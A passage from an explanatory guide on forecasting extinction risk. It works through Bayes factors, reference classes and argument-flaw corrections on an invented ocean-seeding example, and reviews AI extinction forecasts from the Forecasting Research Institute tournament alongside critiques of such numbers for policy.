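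Harms defends the book differently and concedes more. The book argues that everyone will die if somebody builds a superintelligence with modern methods, but it doesn't argue that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. Harms thinks a non-expert would be mistaken to become as pessimistic as the book's authors after reading one short book on a controversial subject, and also calls it fair to criticise Yudkowsky as overconfident. Harms attributes the authors' own pessimism to years of looking for solutions and finding none.

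A forecaster can count that failed search as evidence, though it is hard to inspect. It would be strong evidence if the search would very likely have found any solution that exists by now. But for most of those years nobody had systems like today's to experiment on. Suppose the search had an 80% chance of failing so far if the problem can be solved in time, and a 100% chance if it can't. The Bayes factor is then 1.25, which would raise a 30% credence that the problem can't be solved in time to about 35%.

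## Combining the evidence into a forecast and checking it

A Bayes factor of 1.25 moves a forecast by a few percentage points. Justifying a claim that extinction is nearly certain usually takes a factor in the hundreds or thousands, depending on the forecaster's starting probability.

### How much evidence 90% takes

The survival bound of 0.115% a century is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 869. To raise the probability to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the evidence would have to multiply those odds by about 7,800.

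| Starting credence | Possible source | Factor to reach 50% | Factor to reach 90% | Factor to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Lifespans of other species | 10,000 | 90,000 | 990,000 |
| 0.115% | Survival bound from the Ethiopian fossils | 870 | 7,800 | 86,000 |
| 1% | Median superforecaster in 2022 | 99 | 890 | 9,800 |
| 5% | Nine broad categories of feared inventions | 19 | 170 | 1,900 |

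Five independent facts, each six times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, would together multiply the odds of the claim by about 7,800. But independence is hard to establish, and five experts who have all read the same alarming paper may provide little more evidence than one.

To raise the odds of a claim by a factor of 7,800, evidence must also be of a kind that would turn up less than once in 7,800 times if the claim were false. If one harmless technology in a hundred attracts an argument for doom as persuasive as the columnist's, hearing that argument raises the odds by a factor of at most 100, which would take a probability of 0.115% to about 10%.

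Evidence can sometimes shift the odds by a factor of thousands or millions. The odds against a lottery ticket may be millions to one, but its holder can reasonably believe it won after seeing its number in a newspaper, because a misprint would hardly ever produce that exact number. Astronomers who kept measuring an asteroid's orbit could become just as sure of an impact.

### Where to start with a new hazard

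The 0.01% rate covers only natural hazards, so it is the wrong starting point for ocean seeding. It belongs in the estimate of the probability of extinction without the iron, as the part that comes from natural hazards. The blogger titotal makes a similar point about AI in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

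The starting probability can matter more than the evidence. Suppose a critic starts at 0.01%, the columnist starts at 5%, and they agree that the evidence since then has a combined Bayes factor of 500. The critic ends at about 5% and the columnist at about 96%. No record of past seeding programmes can settle which starting probability is right, so a forecaster should run the calculation from both and check whether the conclusion changes.

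### A full forecast for ocean seeding

This example uses the terms already set for the columnist's claim, which are ten years of large-scale seeding and fewer than 5,000 people alive at the end of 2100. Most of the figures are invented to show the method.

The forecaster begins with three reference classes, weighted by how closely each resembles the programme.

| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Weight | Contribution |
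|---|---|---|---|
| Feared technologies, counted as 81 inventions | 0.6% | 50% | 0.30% |
| Periods when wind carried far more iron to the sea | 0.05% | 40% | 0.02% |
| Ancient losses of oxygen from the sea | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |
| Total | | | 0.82% |

The 5% for ancient oxygen losses is low because those events lasted thousands of years and the forecast covers about 60.

The forecaster then estimates the columnist's route step by step, with each probability assuming the earlier steps have happened.

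- The iron strips oxygen from most of the ocean: 2%.
- Nobody halts or reverses the damage in time: 50%.
- The damage causes a global catastrophe on land: 20%.
- The catastrophe leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: 1%.

The product is 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. Iron might also cause harm in a way that nobody has described. The forecaster puts the chance of a global catastrophe from such harm at 2% and keeps the 1% for the last step, since an unknown catastrophe would also have to kill islanders and inland farmers. This adds 0.02%, ten times as much as the named route, and brings the mechanism estimate to 0.022%.

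The two totals, 0.82% and 0.022%, are estimates of the same probability, so the forecaster should average them rather than add them. Equal weights give 0.42%. Another method is to start at 0.82% and treat the weak mechanism as evidence against extinction. If a serious search would find no strong route 20% of the time when the iron is deadly and 95% of the time when it isn't, the estimate falls to 0.17%.

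Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change | New result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42% |
| Count feared technologies as nine categories (5%) | 1.5% |
| Move 20 points of weight from technologies to oxygen losses | 0.86% |
| Raise the chance that the ocean loses its oxygen from 2% to 20% | 0.43% |
| Raise the chance that a catastrophe kills the last survivors from 1% to 30% | 0.74% |
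| Ignore unknown routes | 0.41% |
| Use only the reference classes | 0.82% |
| Use only the mechanism estimate | 0.022% |

A disagreement between the columnist and a critic about plankton would hardly change the forecast. The forecast depends far more on how much the forecaster trusts the mechanism estimate, how they count past technologies, and whether they think the last survivors would die. If the forecaster used the mechanism estimate alone, the assumption about survivors would change the forecast 30-fold.

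A fair estimate is about 0.4%, with a range from 0.02% to 1.5%. If the programme has a one-in-five chance of going ahead, it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the probability of extinction by 2100. A forecaster could reach the columnist's 95% only by ignoring the reference classes and giving each of the four steps a probability of about 99%.

For a real hazard, the next step is to find out which facts would change the estimate most. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this for AI in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and drew up 75 forecasting questions whose answers would be especially informative about the risk.

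### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that the calculation itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the other possibility. If X is extinction and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument implies a 99% probability of extinction but has a one-in-three chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the forecaster falls back on the probability they would have given without it, say 1%. The combined forecast is 0.99 × 2/3 + 0.01 × 1/3, or about 66%. A fallback of 20% gives about 73%. For the forecast to stay above 95% with a fallback of 1%, the chance of a flaw must be below about 4%.

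Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful work goes wrong. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained an error, though most were rounding or copying mistakes. These fields have data and referees. An argument with several disputed premises about something that has never happened is surely less reliable, so one in three isn't a harsh guess.

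A flaw can lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists didn't yet know that radioactive decay heats rock. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

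The same formula raises very low estimates. A report might put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion but have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when the report is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Particle accelerators are the standard example. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No argument is reliable enough to justify that number. Ord and colleagues examined an earlier safety analysis for another collider, which used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance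 of a mistake somewhere in the analysis. That collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case had ignored the observation selection effect.

Independent arguments help a lot, because three that each had a 10% chance of failing would all fail only once in a thousand times. Mangano and a colleague gave three arguments that the later collider was safe. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have damaged the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

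Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. With no plausible mechanism, they say, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. The risks of seeding and not seeding the ocean don't cancel completely, because a million tonnes of iron has known effects on sea life.

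The equal weighting in the worked forecast already made this kind of correction, since it is equivalent to giving the mechanism estimate a 50% chance of being flawed and using the reference classes if it is. Someone who thinks the chance of a flaw is only 10% gets a forecast of 0.10%, still almost five times the mechanism estimate.

### What 169 forecasters concluded

The most elaborate attempt to make such forecasts was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Over four stages, they forecast alone, then compared reasons and revised their numbers in teams. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-range questions it rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts (reciprocal scoring). It also gave prizes for good explanations.

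The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These medians come from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from a summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
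| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the AI rows are about 30 AI specialists. Even their 3% is a long way from near-certainty.

The superforecasters' median figures for separate causes of extinction (AI, nuclear war, engineered and natural disease, and other natural events) add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% total. Medians don't have to add up, but the gap suggests that the forecasters assigned much of the risk to unlisted or combined causes. Their two natural categories total about 0.006%, close to an estimate for the same period based on the lifespans of other species.

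Debate changed participants' forecasts very little, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger and colleagues think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because forecasts about the more distant future carried less risk of embarrassment. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

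Weaknesses in the tournament may also explain the result. Some participants, commenting on the announcement, said written comments were a poor way to settle hard disagreements, and one said they had forgotten the question by the time replies arrived. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't a random sample. Extinction risk is a common concern in the effective altruism movement, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

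The wording of the question may also affect the forecast. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. The examples shown with the question may have caused some of the difference. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament didn't test this. Writing a forecast both ways, as 0.4% and as 1 in 250, is an easy precaution.

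### How the early questions turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
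| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result came in July 2025, about a decade before the superforecasters' median date.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results was two to four times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. The combined Bayes factor in the experts' favour is far smaller than the roughly 65 that four independent results would give, because a single fact, that AI was improving faster than people expected, explains much of all four.

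By contrast, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend.

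Base rates worked well overall but badly where the underlying process was speeding up. Expecting AI to disappoint people had been a sound rule for decades, but superforecasters who relied on it were using old cases that no longer resembled the new ones. A forecaster can guard against this by using the recent rate of change as well as the long-run average, and by revising quickly after the first large surprise.

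The superforecasters' own estimates give a rough limit on how much the surprise about AI should raise an estimate of extinction. In a survey after the tournament, those who replied gave AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. If cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, or had changed the economy as much, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. Under the same condition, the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who became certain of such AI would therefore raise their estimate about fourfold, unless the surprise also made them doubt their other assumptions.

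The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the early results don't show which group is right about extinction.

The institute now also runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after readers found an error involving a question that asked people to predict others' later judgements. In 2026 the panel updated its forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive and estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, from any cause and from AI alone. Repeating the questions should show whether people revise their long-range forecasts when their near-term ones turn out wrong.

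### Should such numbers guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't act on these forecasts, though they don't object to them as research. They point to how widely estimates varied within the tournament. A quarter of the AI experts gave extinction from AI a probability of at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it a probability too small to see on the chart. The forecasters' written reasons contained no quantitative models, only speculation that anyone might offer.

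They also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens. Officials may misread the resulting numbers. For example, Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

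Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record. The olympiad question was a milestone, and the forecasters got it badly wrong, but everyone could see the error within three years, which won't happen with a forecast of extinction.

Unreliable numbers don't justify acting as if the risk were zero. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that people should go ahead with AI because nobody can foresee the effects of such a radical technology. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, by Scott Alexander, describes this as reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, not knowing what it would do wouldn't reassure anyone. Listing 99 harmless things it might do and one harmful one wouldn't reduce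 the danger to 1%, because the outcomes needn't be equally likely.

Alexander is right that ignorance is a poor argument for safety, but it is no better as an argument for doom. He says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true. Nobody is that ignorant about extinction, because humanity has already survived many feared technologies. Cowen warns that a long argument can create an illusion of predictability, which is also a fair point against a claim that extinction is 95% likely.

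*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor on more practical grounds, arguing that officials often have to decide before good figures exist and that doing nothing is also a decision. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

Officials could ask forecasters how much of the evidence is unknown, as well as asking for a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. At least one face in six has a star, and as many as four could. Judging by the visible faces alone, the probability of a star is one in three. By the same method, a 25% risk of extinction could mean that there is firm evidence on both sides, or that 0.1% of the evidence points to extinction, 0.3% points against it and 99.6%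 is unknown. Lohn admits that the extra numbers are no easier to estimate, and different rules for combining experts' estimates can give very different answers. But officials could use the extra numbers to judge whether more research could change the forecast.

For ocean seeding, the range of 0.02% to 1.5% means between 1.6 million and 123 million expected deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people. If the programme would also save 10 million lives by slowing climate change, the low end favours going ahead and the high end favours a ban. The range is therefore too wide to decide between them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection holds. Yet both ends support starting with small trials and measuring the oxygen in the water, which would cost little and could narrow the range.

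### Faults to look for in a written forecast

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Undefined outcome | "The end of us", with no number of survivors and no date |
| No comparison | A probability with the hazard but none without it |
| Old base rate for a new hazard | Humanity's 200,000 years of survival offered as proof that a recent invention is safe |
| Convenient reference class | A single class, with no reason for leaving out the others |
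| Missing last step | Pages on how billions would die and one sentence on everybody else |
| Double counting | The same doubt lowers two stages, or five experts repeat one source |
| No unknown routes | The total equals the probability of the one route described |
| No allowance for error | A figure above 99% or below one in a million that rests on one argument |
| Ignorance used as evidence | "Nobody knows", followed by "so it's safe" or "so we're doomed" |
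| Nothing could count against it | Good news and bad news both raise the author's confidence |
| False precision | 0.42% where the inputs support only "somewhere between 0.02% and 1.5%" |
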